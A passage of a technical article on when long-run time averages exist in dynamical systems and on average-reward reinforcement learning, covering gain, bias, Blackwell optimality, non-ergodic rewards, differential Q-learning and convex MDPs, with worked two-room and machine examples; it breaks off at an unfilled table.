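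The physical measure is therefore a point mass at the saddle, as it would be if the system came to rest there, even though these trajectories keep leaving it. An owner who minds the departures needs a condition on the trajectory itself, as with the guard who leaves the post at square-numbered steps.

### Averages that depend on the start

A system can have several ergodic measures, each of which determines the long-run average for its own set of starting states. Examples include the robot behind a locked door and a ball that can settle in either of two hollows. The average exists for each starting state, but testing only one won't show that others can lead to different averages. In decision processes, the agent's own policy can also make the average depend on the starting state.

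In higher dimensions, a system can have more than one set of long-run statistics even if some trajectory comes close to every state, and this can be hard to notice. Climenhaga and colleagues report that on a surface, a sufficiently smooth invertible map with such a trajectory has at most one SRB measure.

Ben Ovadia and Burguet (2025), in *Generalized u-Gibbs Measures for C^∞ Diffeomorphisms*, give an extreme case. The state consists of two pairs of numbers, and the rule changes the first pair chaotically while leaving the second pair fixed. Almost every starting state has well-defined time averages, but these differ with the value of the second pair. The system has no physical measure because the starting states that share any one value of the second pair have zero volume.

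Averages can therefore exist even when there is no physical measure. Here the owner could fix the dial and state the target for that setting. As a precaution, the owner can look for quantities that the rule never changes, since each could be a dial.

### Averages that never settle

In a worse failure, the running average never settles. Suppose a robot's log records 1 for each step in room A and 0 for each step elsewhere, in alternating blocks that double in length: 1, 00, 1111, 00000000 and so on. The share of ones is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block of zeros. At the ends of the later blocks of ones it is 5/7, then 21/31, then 85/127, approaching 2/3. The running average therefore keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

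A longer log doesn't make the fraction of time in room A settle, because each new block is one step longer than all the earlier blocks combined. The robot has spent 67 per cent of its time in A after 127 steps, and 33 per cent after 255. There is therefore no long-run average to compare with a target of "half the time in A". A target of "at least 30 per cent" still makes sense if it is applied to the lower limit, as Forejt and Krčál do, and the robot meets it.

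Taking the average of the running averages narrows the swing to between about 47 and 53 per cent but doesn't remove it. *Ergodic Formalism for topological Attractors and historic behavior* (2021) cites a proof by Jordan and two co-authors that if the ordinary time average of a bounded quantity doesn't converge, repeated averaging never produces convergence. A different weighting can produce it. If step t has weight 1/t, every doubling of the elapsed time counts equally, and the robot's share converges to one half. But the first thousand steps then count about as much as all the other steps up to a million, which few owners would want.

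Ruelle said a trajectory has historic behaviour if the time average of some continuous quantity along it does not converge. A finite Markov chain with fixed probabilities shows this behaviour with probability 0, so a robot can show it with positive probability only if it has infinitely many possible states or a policy that keeps changing.

Bowen found a simple system in which the long-run average normally fails to exist. A point moves in the plane inside an eye-shaped loop. The corners of the eye are two saddles, and the upper and lower lids are paths that lead from one saddle to the other. A trajectory that starts inside, away from the resting point in the middle, spirals outwards and follows the lids more and more closely. It moves back and forth between the corners, and each time it stays near a corner for longer than it stayed near the last one.

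If every stay is r times as long as the one before, the share of time at either corner swings between 1/(1 + r) and r/(1 + r). Doubling stays give 1/3 and 2/3 again, and ninefold stays give 10 and 90 per cent. In Young's figure-eight the pauses grow too, but they all take place at the same saddle, so the average converges. (The names can confuse: Ben Ovadia and Burguet use "Bowen's eye" for a system with a single saddle.)

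### How common historic behaviour is

Labouriau and Rodrigues (2016) note in *On Takens' Last Problem* that a small change to the equations in Bowen's example breaks the paths between the saddles and removes the historic behaviour. Independent random noise at every step, if it has a density, also removes it for almost every starting point. Noise that isn't independent can create historic behaviour. For example, if a room drifts towards the temperature its heating is set to, its average temperature settles when the setting is fixed, but never settles if someone switches the heating on and off for periods that keep doubling.

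The logistic map with factor 4 also has historic starts. Some trajectories alternate between staying near 0 and staying near 0.75, for periods that double in length, so their average swings between about 0.25 and 0.5. These starts have total length zero, as Birkhoff's theorem requires, but historic starts can still form a residual set, which is a set that contains the overlap of a sequence of open sets, each of which comes arbitrarily close to every point. *Geometric Lorenz flows with historic behavior* (2015) describes how a theorem of Dowker's gives residual sets of historic starts for various one-dimensional maps. Topologists call the members of a residual set typical, but a random start may hit the set with probability 0, and probability is usually the better guide for choosing a target.

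Changing the factor 4 can change the answer. Labouriau and Rodrigues cite a result by Hofbauer and Keller that for some other values of a in x → ax(1 − x), almost every trajectory is historic. *Historic behaviour vs. physical measures for irrational flows with multiple stopping points* (2020) studies another family, in which a point travels round the surface of a doughnut at a fixed irrational angle and its speed falls to zero at two places. Whether the averages settle depends on the angle and the positions of the stopping points, and historic behaviour is more common.

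These examples all need some special arrangement. In 2008, Takens asked whether historic behaviour from a set of starting points with positive volume can persist across a class of smooth systems. The answer to this question, now known as Takens' last problem, depends on what counts as a class. Kiriki and Soma gave the first positive answer in 2017, for invertible maps of surfaces. They worked near a homoclinic tangency, where the set of points that approach a saddle touches, without crossing, the set of points that come from it. They showed that in certain open sets of maps, every map has others arbitrarily close to it that show historic behaviour from an open set of starting points. Berger and Biebler extended this to infinitely smooth and analytic maps, Barrientos to higher dimensions, and Labouriau and Rodrigues to flows in three dimensions.

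Kiriki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Takens' Last Problem and Strong Pluripotency*, found an open set of surface maps in which two opposite kinds of map are dense, so every map in the set has maps of both kinds arbitrarily close to it. One kind has historic behaviour from an open set of starts, while the other has a physical measure that sits on a saddle-type orbit instead of on an attractor. Kiriki, Nakano and Soma (2026), in *Pluripotency of Wandering Dynamics*, proved a similar result in three or more dimensions. Yamamoto (2026), in *Homoclinic Tangency of Codimension 2 and Historic Wandering Domains*, constructed a four-dimensional map with a more degenerate tangency than earlier results covered, and both kinds of map occur arbitrarily close to it.

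An engineer therefore could not determine from measurements of finite precision whether a system in one of these open sets lacks long-run averages from a positive volume of starting states. That volume may be very small, however, and none of these results shows that a typical machine is in such a set. It is also unknown whether historic behaviour can be robust, meaning that every system in some open set has it from a positive volume of starting states.

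### Viana's conjecture

Viana conjectured that a smooth map has a physical measure, and so well-behaved statistics, if almost every starting point has only non-zero Lyapunov exponents (as stated by Buzzi, Crovisier and Sarig, 2022, in *Another Proof of Burguet's Existence Theorem for SRB Measures*). These exponents are the average exponential rates at which tiny separations between trajectories grow or shrink. Ben Ovadia and Burguet point out that the condition can be tested physically by choosing starting points at random and seeing whether nearby trajectories separate. A finite run gives only evidence, since the exponents are themselves long-run averages.

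The conjecture holds for infinitely smooth invertible maps of surfaces. Burguet (2021), in *SRB Measures for C^∞ Surface Diffeomorphisms*, proved that such a map has an SRB measure exactly when the starts with a positive exponent have positive area, and that almost all of these starts have the time averages of some ergodic SRB measure. Buzzi and colleagues gave a second proof that the measure exists. By Burguet's result, the time averages settle for almost every start with a positive exponent, even though sensitive dependence on the start makes the individual trajectories hard to predict. Historic starts on these surfaces therefore have no positive exponent, apart from a set of zero area.

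The guarantee is weaker for less smooth maps. For a map that is r times differentiable, Burguet's result covers only exponents above R/r, where R is the fastest long-run rate of stretching anywhere in the system. With r = 2, the result applies only if small errors grow at more than half that rate.

In higher dimensions, exponential error growth does not guarantee an SRB measure. Burguet combines a figure-eight attractor with an independent chaotic map of a surface. The chaotic part makes errors grow exponentially, but the combined system has no SRB measure. Its averages still converge, because the fraction of time the figure-eight part spends near the saddle tends to 1 and the chaotic part has definite statistics of its own. Together these give a physical measure, so the lack of an SRB measure would not matter to an owner who only wants the average to exist.

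Ben Ovadia and Burguet proved a strong form of the conjecture for infinitely smooth invertible maps in any dimension. They consider starts from which separations grow exponentially in some directions and shrink exponentially in all the others, in a precise sense that doesn't assume the exponents exist as limits. From almost every such start, time averages converge to the averages under an ergodic SRB measure. They do not know whether finitely many SRB measures cover all these starts, so an owner can't assume there is a short list of possible values, even where the averages exist.

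## Writing the goal as a long-run average of reward

Once long-run averages exist, an owner can turn a goal into a number for an agent to maximize. The owner pays a reward at every step, such as a machine's output in that hour, and ranks policies by the reward they bring in per step over the long run. This number is a policy's gain. For a policy that starts in state s, it is

g(s) = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}]

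where E is the expected value, an average over all the runs that chance could produce. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace this criterion to Howard's work in 1960.

The gain also equals the sum of d(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions, where d is the occupancy measure. The two-room patrol leaves A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.3, so its gain is 0.25 if the owner gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 otherwise.

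### Gain, bias and the Bellman equation

The patrol earns 0.25 per step in the long run from either room, but it earns more in total if it starts in B, because it will probably spend its first few steps there. The bias h(s) measures this advantage. It is the sum, over all steps, of the expected reward minus the gain. From B, the expected rewards are 1, 0.7, 0.52, 0.412 and so on. They exceed 0.25 by 0.75, 0.45, 0.27, 0.162 and so on. These differences add up to 1.875. From A, the same calculation gives −0.625.

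Gain and bias together satisfy an equation that most algorithms in this field try to solve. Over a large number of steps T, a policy's expected total reward from s is about g·T + h(s). That total is also the first reward plus the total for the other T − 1 steps from the next state, so

g·T + h(s) = r(s) + g·(T − 1) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s)·h(s′)

Subtracting g·(T − 1) from both sides gives the average-reward Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

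g + h(s) = r(s) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s)·h(s′)

For the patrol in room A, this becomes 0.25 + h(A) = 0.9·h(A) + 0.1·h(B), so h(B) − h(A) = 2.5, which matches the two sums above.

If the agent can choose its actions, the best gain g* satisfies

g* + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a)·h(s′) ]

provided that it is the same from every state. An agent that takes a maximizing action in every state achieves the best gain. In the two-room building, g* = 1 and h(B) − h(A) = 1. The best policy is to go to B and stay there, and a robot that starts in A loses one step's pay on the way.

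The equation determines only the differences between biases, because adding the same constant to every h(s) leaves it true, as Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann point out in *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025). One can fix the constant by requiring the biases to average zero over the policy's stationary distribution, as 1.875 and −0.625 do.

The sum that defines the bias may also not converge. If the robot starts from A and changes room at every step, its gain is 0.5, and its running total of reward minus gain alternates between −0.5 and 0. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) therefore defines the bias as the long-run average of the running totals, which is −0.25 here.

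### When the gain depends on the start

In a finite Markov chain, a recurrent class is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and in which it can get from every state to every other. All other states are transient, meaning that the chain eventually stops visiting them. A chain with one recurrent class has the same long-run averages whichever state it starts in. If a chain has several, the averages can depend on which class it ends up in.

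An MDP is unichain if every stationary policy, meaning one that doesn't change over time, produces a chain with a single recurrent class. Each stationary policy then has the same gain from every starting state. An MDP is multichain if at least one stationary policy produces two or more recurrent classes. The two-room building is multichain because, if the robot always stays where it is, each room is its own recurrent class. That policy has a gain of 0 when the robot starts in A and 1 when it starts in B.

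The *best* gain in the building is 1 from either room, because a robot in A can walk to B. An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. In such an MDP, the best gain is the same from every start. This also holds under a weaker condition that Dewanto and Gallagher describe, weakly communicating, which allows additional states that are transient under every policy.

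If the building has a stairwell that the robot can fall into but not climb out of, the best gain is 0 from the stairwell and 1 from either room, so the Bellman equation with a single g* no longer applies. The agent first has to use g(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a)·g(s′) to find the actions that keep its expected gain as high as possible, and then choose among them by reward and bias.

The limit in the definition of the gain may not exist for policies that depend on the history, such as one that alternates between the rooms for stays of doubling length. In a finite unichain MDP, an owner can ignore such policies without loss. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, cite the standard result that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal among all policies that have an occupancy measure. This is because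 the possible occupancy measures form a convex set whose corners come from deterministic policies, and a weighted sum of rewards always reaches its maximum at a corner. An owner who needs a random route, or exactly a quarter of the time in B, therefore usually needs an objective that is not linear in the occupancy measure.

### Comparison with discounting

Most work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, uses a different criterion. It multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

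V(s) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

This sum stays finite even though the agent never stops. Discounting also has a natural meaning in some problems. Dewanto and Gallagher mention interest rates, and a constant probability 1 − γ per step that something outside the agent's control ends the run. Without such a reason, someone has to choose γ arbitrarily, and the choice can change which policy is best.

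Suppose a robot can work at a near bench for a reward of 1 per step, or walk for ten steps without reward to a far bench where it gets 2 per step. The discounted return is 1/(1 − γ) for the near bench and 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) for the far bench, so the far bench is better only if γ¹⁰ is more than ½, or γ is more than about 0.933. This threshold rises to about 0.993 for a walk of a hundred steps and 0.9993 for a thousand, and no fixed γ below 1 is high enough for every walk. Under the average criterion, the far bench is better for a walk of any length, because its gain is 2 and the near bench's is 1.

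A robot with a 6.7 per cent risk of breaking down permanently at each step has an even chance of surviving the ten-step walk, so the two benches are about equally good for it. A γ of 0.9 makes a robot with no such risk act as though it had one.

The two criteria are closely related. Blackwell showed in 1962 that, for a stationary policy in a finite MDP,

V(s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + (a term that vanishes as γ → 1)

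For the patrol starting in B with γ = 0.99, the gain contributes 25 and the bias 1.875, for a total of 26.875, compared with an exact value of about 26.847. As γ approaches 1, g/(1 − γ) grows without limit, so any difference in gain eventually outweighs everything else. If two policies have equal gains, the one with the larger bias has the higher value once γ is close enough to 1.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold less than 1. Every finite MDP has such a policy, and it also has the highest long-run average reward. Discounting with γ close enough to 1 will therefore find it, but it's hard to know how close is enough. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study this threshold in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, for two-player games with perfect information, which include MDPs as the one-player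 case. They cite random examples in which the necessary 1/(1 − γ) grows with the number of states n like 2^(n/3), which is about a million for 60 states. The running time of standard discounted methods also grows with 1/(1 − γ). It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find Blackwell-optimal policies in these games.

The requirement on γ is milder if the owner wants only the best gain and nothing in the process is random. For whole-number rewards, Allamigeon and colleagues cite a bound of 8Wn³ on how large 1/(1 − γ) needs to be, where W is the largest reward and n is the number of states. The two-bench problem has 11 states and a largest reward of 2, so the bound guarantees the right answer once γ is above about 0.99995. The true threshold is much lower, at 0.933, but an owner can calculate the bound without solving the problem first.

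### An objective from which γ drops out

Discounting gives each policy a separate value for every starting state, so ranking policies by a single number requires averaging over states. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, show what happens if one weights each state by the share of time the policy spends there. A start drawn from the policy's stationary distribution leaves the state with that same distribution at every later step. The expected reward is then g at every step, and the weighted average of the discounted values is

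Σₛ d(s)·V(s) = g + γ·g + γ²·g + … = g/(1 − γ)

For the patrol with γ = 0.99, V(A) is about 24.384 and V(B) is about 26.847, and 0.75·V(A) + 0.25·V(B) is exactly 25. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so γ doesn't affect their ranking.

Ordinary discounted algorithms, however, don't necessarily maximize the gain. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, and Naik and colleagues stress that γ still affects that choice. With γ = 0.9, such an algorithm would keep the robot at the near bench.

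Their main argument against discounting concerns agents that can't represent every possible policy, such as those that use a neural network of limited size. If every policy is available, one has the highest discounted value in every state, but in a restricted set one policy may be better in some states and worse in others, so there may be no best policy. The gain avoids this problem by giving each policy one number, at least when the gain does not depend on the starting state. One could instead rank policies by their discounted value from a typical starting state, but Naik and colleagues object that an agent in a continuing task may never see that state again. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) similarly objects that the results of discounting depend on the distribution of starting states. These objections matter less if the owner does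 care about the first few hours.

### Finite losses that the gain ignores

The most serious objection to the gain is that it is unaffected by any finite loss, however large. A robot that stands idle for a million steps before walking to the far bench still has a gain of 2. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes gain-optimal policies as poorly suited to practice for this reason, and Boone and Tuynman call the gain "often too asymptotic".

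One solution is to break ties by bias. A policy is bias optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain. Walking straight to the far bench has a bias of −20, since the robot misses ten payments of 2, while standing idle first lowers the bias by another two million. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) gives an example in which all stationary policies have the same gain. Comparing their biases identifies the best one, while discounting does so only if γ is above 10/11.

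Ties in the bias are possible too. Suppose one policy earns 1 now and nothing afterwards, and another earns nothing now, 1 at the next step and nothing after that. Both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1, but their discounted values are 1 and γ. Veinott's n-discount criteria, introduced in 1969, separate such cases. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every start,

lim (γ → 1) (V^π*(s) − V^π(s)) / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0

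With n = −1, the criterion compares gains, and with n = 0 it also compares biases. With n = 1, it favours earning the reward now, because the difference, 1 − γ, is divided by 1 − γ to give 1. Each higher n is at least as strict as the one before. Dewanto and Gallagher report that setting n to the number of states is always enough for Blackwell optimality.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of tie-breaking to train language models. It seeks a policy that is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate policies, gives the shortest responses. A Blackwell-optimal policy does both, because a discount factor just below 1 makes a late success worth slightly less than an early one.

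These criteria only answer part of the objection, because finite losses affect the choice of policy only when gains are exactly equal. Suppose a robot at a bench that gives a reward of 2 per step could walk for a million steps, without reward, to a bench that gives 2.0001. The robot would lose two million in reward during the walk and need twenty billion steps at the new bench to make it up, which is more than 600 years at one step per second. It should still walk according to gain, bias, n-discount and Blackwell optimality. An owner who cares about the next ten years should choose a finite horizon, or a discount factor that reflects that time span.

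Exact ties also make it hard to learn from data which policy is best. In Boone and Tuynman's example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and collects an extra reward at the start, while another earns 2 + θ per step. If the unknown θ is exactly 0, the extra reward makes the first policy better, but if θ is even slightly positive, the second is better. No amount of noisy data can prove that θ is exactly 0. For communicating MDPs, Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm for each criterion whose probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero with more data. But unless exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman conditions for both gain and bias, the agent can't know in finite time, at a chosen level of confidence, that its answer is right. This holds for every criterion from the gain to Blackwell optimality.

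### Many runs and one run

The gain averages over all possible runs, but an owner with one robot sees only one run. In a finite unichain MDP under a fixed policy, the long-run average reward in that run equals the gain with probability 1. The two can differ if there are several recurrent classes, as in the locked-door example, where each run receives a reward of either 0 or 1 per step forever.

In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, so the direct route looks better when single trips are compared. But a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually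 be destroyed, after 99 deliveries on average.

The mistake comes from averaging over a single trip. The gain ranks the two routes correctly as long as "destroyed" is one of the states. The direct route then has a gain of 0, because every run ends in a state that gives no reward, while the safe route has a gain of 4 per step.

Maximizing the gain does not solve Baumann and colleagues' main example. An agent starts with 100 units of wealth and repeatedly stakes a fraction α of it on a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent of the stake on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. If it stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5 per cent per round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical run has about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent per round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

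After a hundred rounds, expected wealth is about 13,150, mainly because of a few runs that end with enormous wealth. A run with fifty heads ends with about 0.5, and only about 14 per cent of runs end above 100. After a thousand rounds, only about one run in 7,000 ends above 100.

If the reward is the change in wealth, average-reward learning has the same flaw as ordinary expected-value learning. It also takes an expected value before comparing policies, so it would lead to staking everything. The theorem that equates the long-run average with the expected value does not apply, because each reward depends on the wealth so far. Adding wealth to the state doesn't help, since there are then infinitely many states and their distribution never converges.

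A better choice of reward solves the problem. If the agent receives the change in the *logarithm* of its wealth, each round's reward depends only on the stake and the coin. The long-run average is then the same on almost every run:

½·ln(1 + 0.5α) + ½·ln(1 − 0.4α)

This is about −0.053 when the agent stakes everything. It is highest at α = 0.25, where typical wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent per round, and it is negative for any α above 0.5. The expected value is still the right figure for an owner who runs very many agents and pools their wealth after every round.

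An agent may not know that its rewards multiply. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) proposes learning a suitable transformation, like the logarithm here, from recorded returns. Without it, PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned policies for the coin game that still lost wealth, though more slowly than staking everything. With the learned transformation, PPO found a winning policy.

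Baumann and colleagues review two other remedies. *Beyond expected value* (2025) adds to the usual objective an estimate of the growth rate along a single run, based on a geometric mean. The other has the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that training exposes it to compounding losses. Both improved results in the coin game. So far, researchers have tried all three remedies only in simple environments, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. There is no established measure of how strongly an ordinary benchmark is affected.

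An MDP can also have a non-ergodic state process that doesn't affect its average reward. If both rooms give a reward of 1 per step, a locked door between them doesn't change any average of reward. An owner therefore needs to check the rewards as well as the states.

### Differential Q-learning

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can still learn a policy with a high gain. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduced an algorithm called differential Q-learning. It keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), which estimate how good each action is relative to the gain, and a single number R̄, which estimates the best gain. After the agent takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in S′, the algorithm computes an error

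δ = R − R̄ + maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)

and then makes two corrections:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α·δ

R̄ ← R̄ + η·α·δ

Here α is a small step size (not the stake in the coin game) and η is a positive constant. The error is the difference between a new estimate, based on the latest reward, and the old estimate Q(S, A). If the step went better than expected, both Q(S, A) and R̄ rise.

The table shows four steps in the two-room building, where every step that begins in B gives a reward of 1. All estimates start at 0, with α = 0.1 and η = 1.

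| State and action | Reward | δ | New entry | New R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, stay | 1 | 1 | Q(B, stay) = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.9 | Q(B, stay) = 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B, go | 1 | 0.81 | Q(B, go) = 0.081 | 0.271 |
| A, stay | 0 | −0.271 | Q(A, stay) = −0.0271 | 0.2439 |

The agent already rates staying higher than going in B, and going higher than staying in A, where Q(A, go) is still 0. With enough further practice, R̄ approaches 1, and the table entries approach 1.25 for staying in B, 0.25 for going from either state, and −0.75 for staying in A.

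In this example, the four entries always add up to R̄ because every correction changes their sum and R̄ by the same amount. This relationship determines the constant that the Bellman equation leaves open. RVI Q-learning, an older method, instead uses a reference value, such as the entry for one chosen state and action. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier ancestor, R-learning, which needs a separate step size for the gain estimate and skips that estimate's update whenever the agent explores.

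Wan and colleagues proved that R̄ and the policy's gain both converge to the best gain under five conditions. The MDP must be communicating, and the Bellman equation's solution must be unique up to an additive constant. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must keep trying every action in every state forever, and it must not try some of them vanishingly rarely compared with others.

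They tested Differential Q-learning on a queue for ten servers. Customers pay 1, 2, 4 or 8 according to their priority, and the agent accepts or rejects whoever is at the front. Over 30 runs of 80,000 steps, the reward per step typically rose from about 2.2, which is what accepting everyone earns, to about 2.6. The best possible figure was close to 2.7, but the agent was still choosing 10 per cent of its actions by an exploration rule. RVI Q-learning, which needs a reference entry that Differential Q-learning does not, did equally well with a good entry and much worse with a rarely visited one.

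### Results and missing guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Average-reward methods are less well understood than discounted ones, though recent work has narrowed the gap. One reason they are harder to analyze is that a discounted Bellman update multiplies the largest error in a table of values by at most γ, whereas an average-reward update may not shrink it at all. If every estimate is 5 too high, they are all still 5 too high after the update. Mustafin and colleagues showed that value iteration, which repeats the update with known probabilities, still converges geometrically if there is a single optimal policy and it is unichain. They measured the spread of the errors, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to every error.

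*Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the bias of a fixed policy from samples. The method requires the bias to average zero and uses two independent runs to enforce this. The number of samples needed then grows with the square of a measure of the problem's difficulty, whereas in most earlier guarantees it grows with the fourth power. A problem ten times harder on this measure therefore needs about a hundred times as many samples, rather than ten thousand times as many. The exact comparison is less certain because the papers define the measure slightly differently.

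*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) analyses a method for learning a good policy by repeatedly shifting probability towards better actions. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and let t be the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on the current one. The paper improves the best earlier bound on the number of samples needed from S·A·t³ to S·t³ + S·A·t², ignoring constants and other factors. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a mixing time of 100, the new bound is about a ninth of the old one. The paper also proves that no method can evaluate the actions with substantially fewer samples.

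Other researchers have extended the kinds of goal an agent can learn:

- Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, presents a deep-learning method that maximizes the gain while it keeps long-run average costs below set limits. An owner could use it to ask for high output with the machine offline at most 5 per cent of the time.
- Rojas and Lee (2025), in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, developed the first algorithms that learn the whole long-run distribution of rewards per step. This distinguishes a steady 1 per step from 100 every hundredth step. Their algorithms performed about as well as ones that learn only the average.
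- Colaço Carr and colleagues replace rewards with preferences between pairs of outcomes, and tested a deep-learning version on 13 problems. In unichain problems with known probabilities, an exact solution takes only polynomial time.
- Shtossel and colleagues consider actions of different lengths. An action that earns 30 in ten minutes beats one that earns 10 in one minute if the owner averages per action, but not per minute. They tested their method on a two-state problem and on Bitcoin trading data.

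The theory of average reward is still less complete than the theory of discounting. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a long monograph on how much data agents need, covers discounted and finite-horizon problems but has no chapter on average reward. The guarantees from Tian and colleagues and from Arda and Eryilmaz cover tables and linear approximations, but not the neural networks that many applications use.

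They also rely on strong assumptions about the process. Arda and Eryilmaz assume that under every policy the robot can get from every state to every other. The two-room building violates this, because a robot that always stays put never reaches the other room. They cite a method by Lee and Ryu that does cover multichain problems, but it aims only for the best policy within a restricted class. Its guarantee also requires about a million times as many samples to make the error ten times smaller, compared with a hundred times as many under Arda and Eryilmaz's stronger assumption.

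## Writing the goal as a distribution over states

Maximizing an average reward suits an owner who wants as much of something as possible, but not one who wants a particular mix. Suppose a machine has two states, on and off, and should run 70 per cent of the time and cool down for the rest. At each step, its controller can leave it as it is or switch it. The owner prefers 70 per cent to both 60 and 80, so a fixed reward for each hour of running doesn't express this preference. Instead, the owner can write down a target distribution, q(on) = 0.7 and q(off) = 0.3, and judge a policy by how far the long-run shares of time in each state are from q.

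### The polytope of achievable shares

The occupancy measure d(s, a) of a policy has no negative entries, and its entries add up to 1. The system also has to arrive in each state as often as it is there:

Σₐ d(s, a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ p(s | s′, a′)·d(s′, a′) for every state s

These conditions are all linear, so the occupancy measures that satisfy them form a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube.

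For the machine, the polytope is a triangle. It has four state-action pairs, but in the long run the machine switches off as often as it switches on, so d(on, switch) = d(off, switch). The triangle's three corners are staying on forever, staying off forever and switching at every step. Every other occupancy measure is a weighted average of these. For example, a policy that switches off with probability 0.3 and on with probability 0.7 has weights of 0.49, 0.09 and 0.42.

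Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simpler polytope that ignores actions and records only the share of each state. For every reward on states, at least one of the best policies lies at a corner of this polytope, and every corner is best for some reward. They use discounted shares, but the same geometry applies to long-run shares. The machine's polytope is then a line from 0 to 100 per cent on, with a corner at each end. (Switching at every step is now in the middle of the line, so a deterministic policy need not be a corner.)

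The gain shows why rewards favour corners. If the machine earns r(on) for each step on and r(off) for each step off, then

gain = r(off) + d(on)·(r(on) − r(off))

If running gives more reward than cooling, the best policy keeps the machine on all the time, and if it gives less, the best policy keeps it off. If the rewards are equal, every share of time spent running is equally good. So no fixed reward on states makes running 70 per cent of the time the only best choice.

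Rewarding actions as well doesn't solve the problem. The owner could give a reward of 1 for every step except those on which the machine stays off. Every policy that never leaves it off for two steps in a row then has a gain of 1. These policies lie along one edge of the triangle and keep the machine on for 50 to 100 per cent of the time. That range includes 70 per cent, but a policy that achieves it has no higher gain than the others on the edge.

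### Measuring the distance from a target

A common way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(d‖q) = Σₛ d(s)·ln(d(s)/q(s))

It is zero when d = q and positive otherwise. Its value is about 0.36 if the machine is always on, 1.20 if always off and 0.09 if on half the time. Minimizing it means having the machine on exactly 70 per cent of the time.

As with the patrols, the shares don't determine how often the machine switches. Switching off with probability 0.3 and on with probability 0.7 produces the required shares, and so do probabilities of 0.03 and 0.07. On average, the machine runs for 3.3 steps at a time and then cools for 1.4 with the first pair, compared with 33 and 14 steps with the second. If the motor overheats after ten steps, only the first pair is useful, and even then the machine sometimes runs for longer than ten steps.

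An owner who wants to control how often switching happens can set targets for state-action pairs. Suppose the targets are to stay on in 49 per cent of steps, stay off in 9 per cent, and make each kind of switch in 21 per cent. The policy must then switch off with probability 0.3 when on, and switch on with probability 0.7 when off. The slower policy misses these targets because it makes each kind of switch in 2.1 per cent of steps.

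### Convex MDPs

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) studies goals of this kind in general. In a convex MDP, the agent minimizes a convex function f of its occupancy measure. A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points never exceeds the same mixture of its values at those points. The KL divergence from a target is convex. So is squared distance, and an agent can imitate an expert by minimizing the squared distance between their occupancy measures. Ordinary reward maximization is the special case in which f is linear.

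Some convex goals provably have no fixed reward with the same set of best occupancy measures. For example, visiting states as evenly as possible may require a random policy, which maximizing a fixed reward never does.

Their solution lets the reward change during training. A smooth convex function is the highest of all its tangent planes, and each plane is linear, so minimizing any one plane is an ordinary reward problem. This makes the convex MDP a game between two players. One picks a plane, which sets the reward, and the other picks the best policy for that reward. In a simple version of the game, the first player picks the plane tangent to f at the average of the occupancy measures so far.

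In the machine example, f is half the squared distance between the machine's state shares and the target. The reward for each state is then its target share minus its average share so far. The table shows rounds 2 to 5. In round 1, the policy happened to keep the machine on.

| Round | Average share on so far | Reward for on | Reward for off | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
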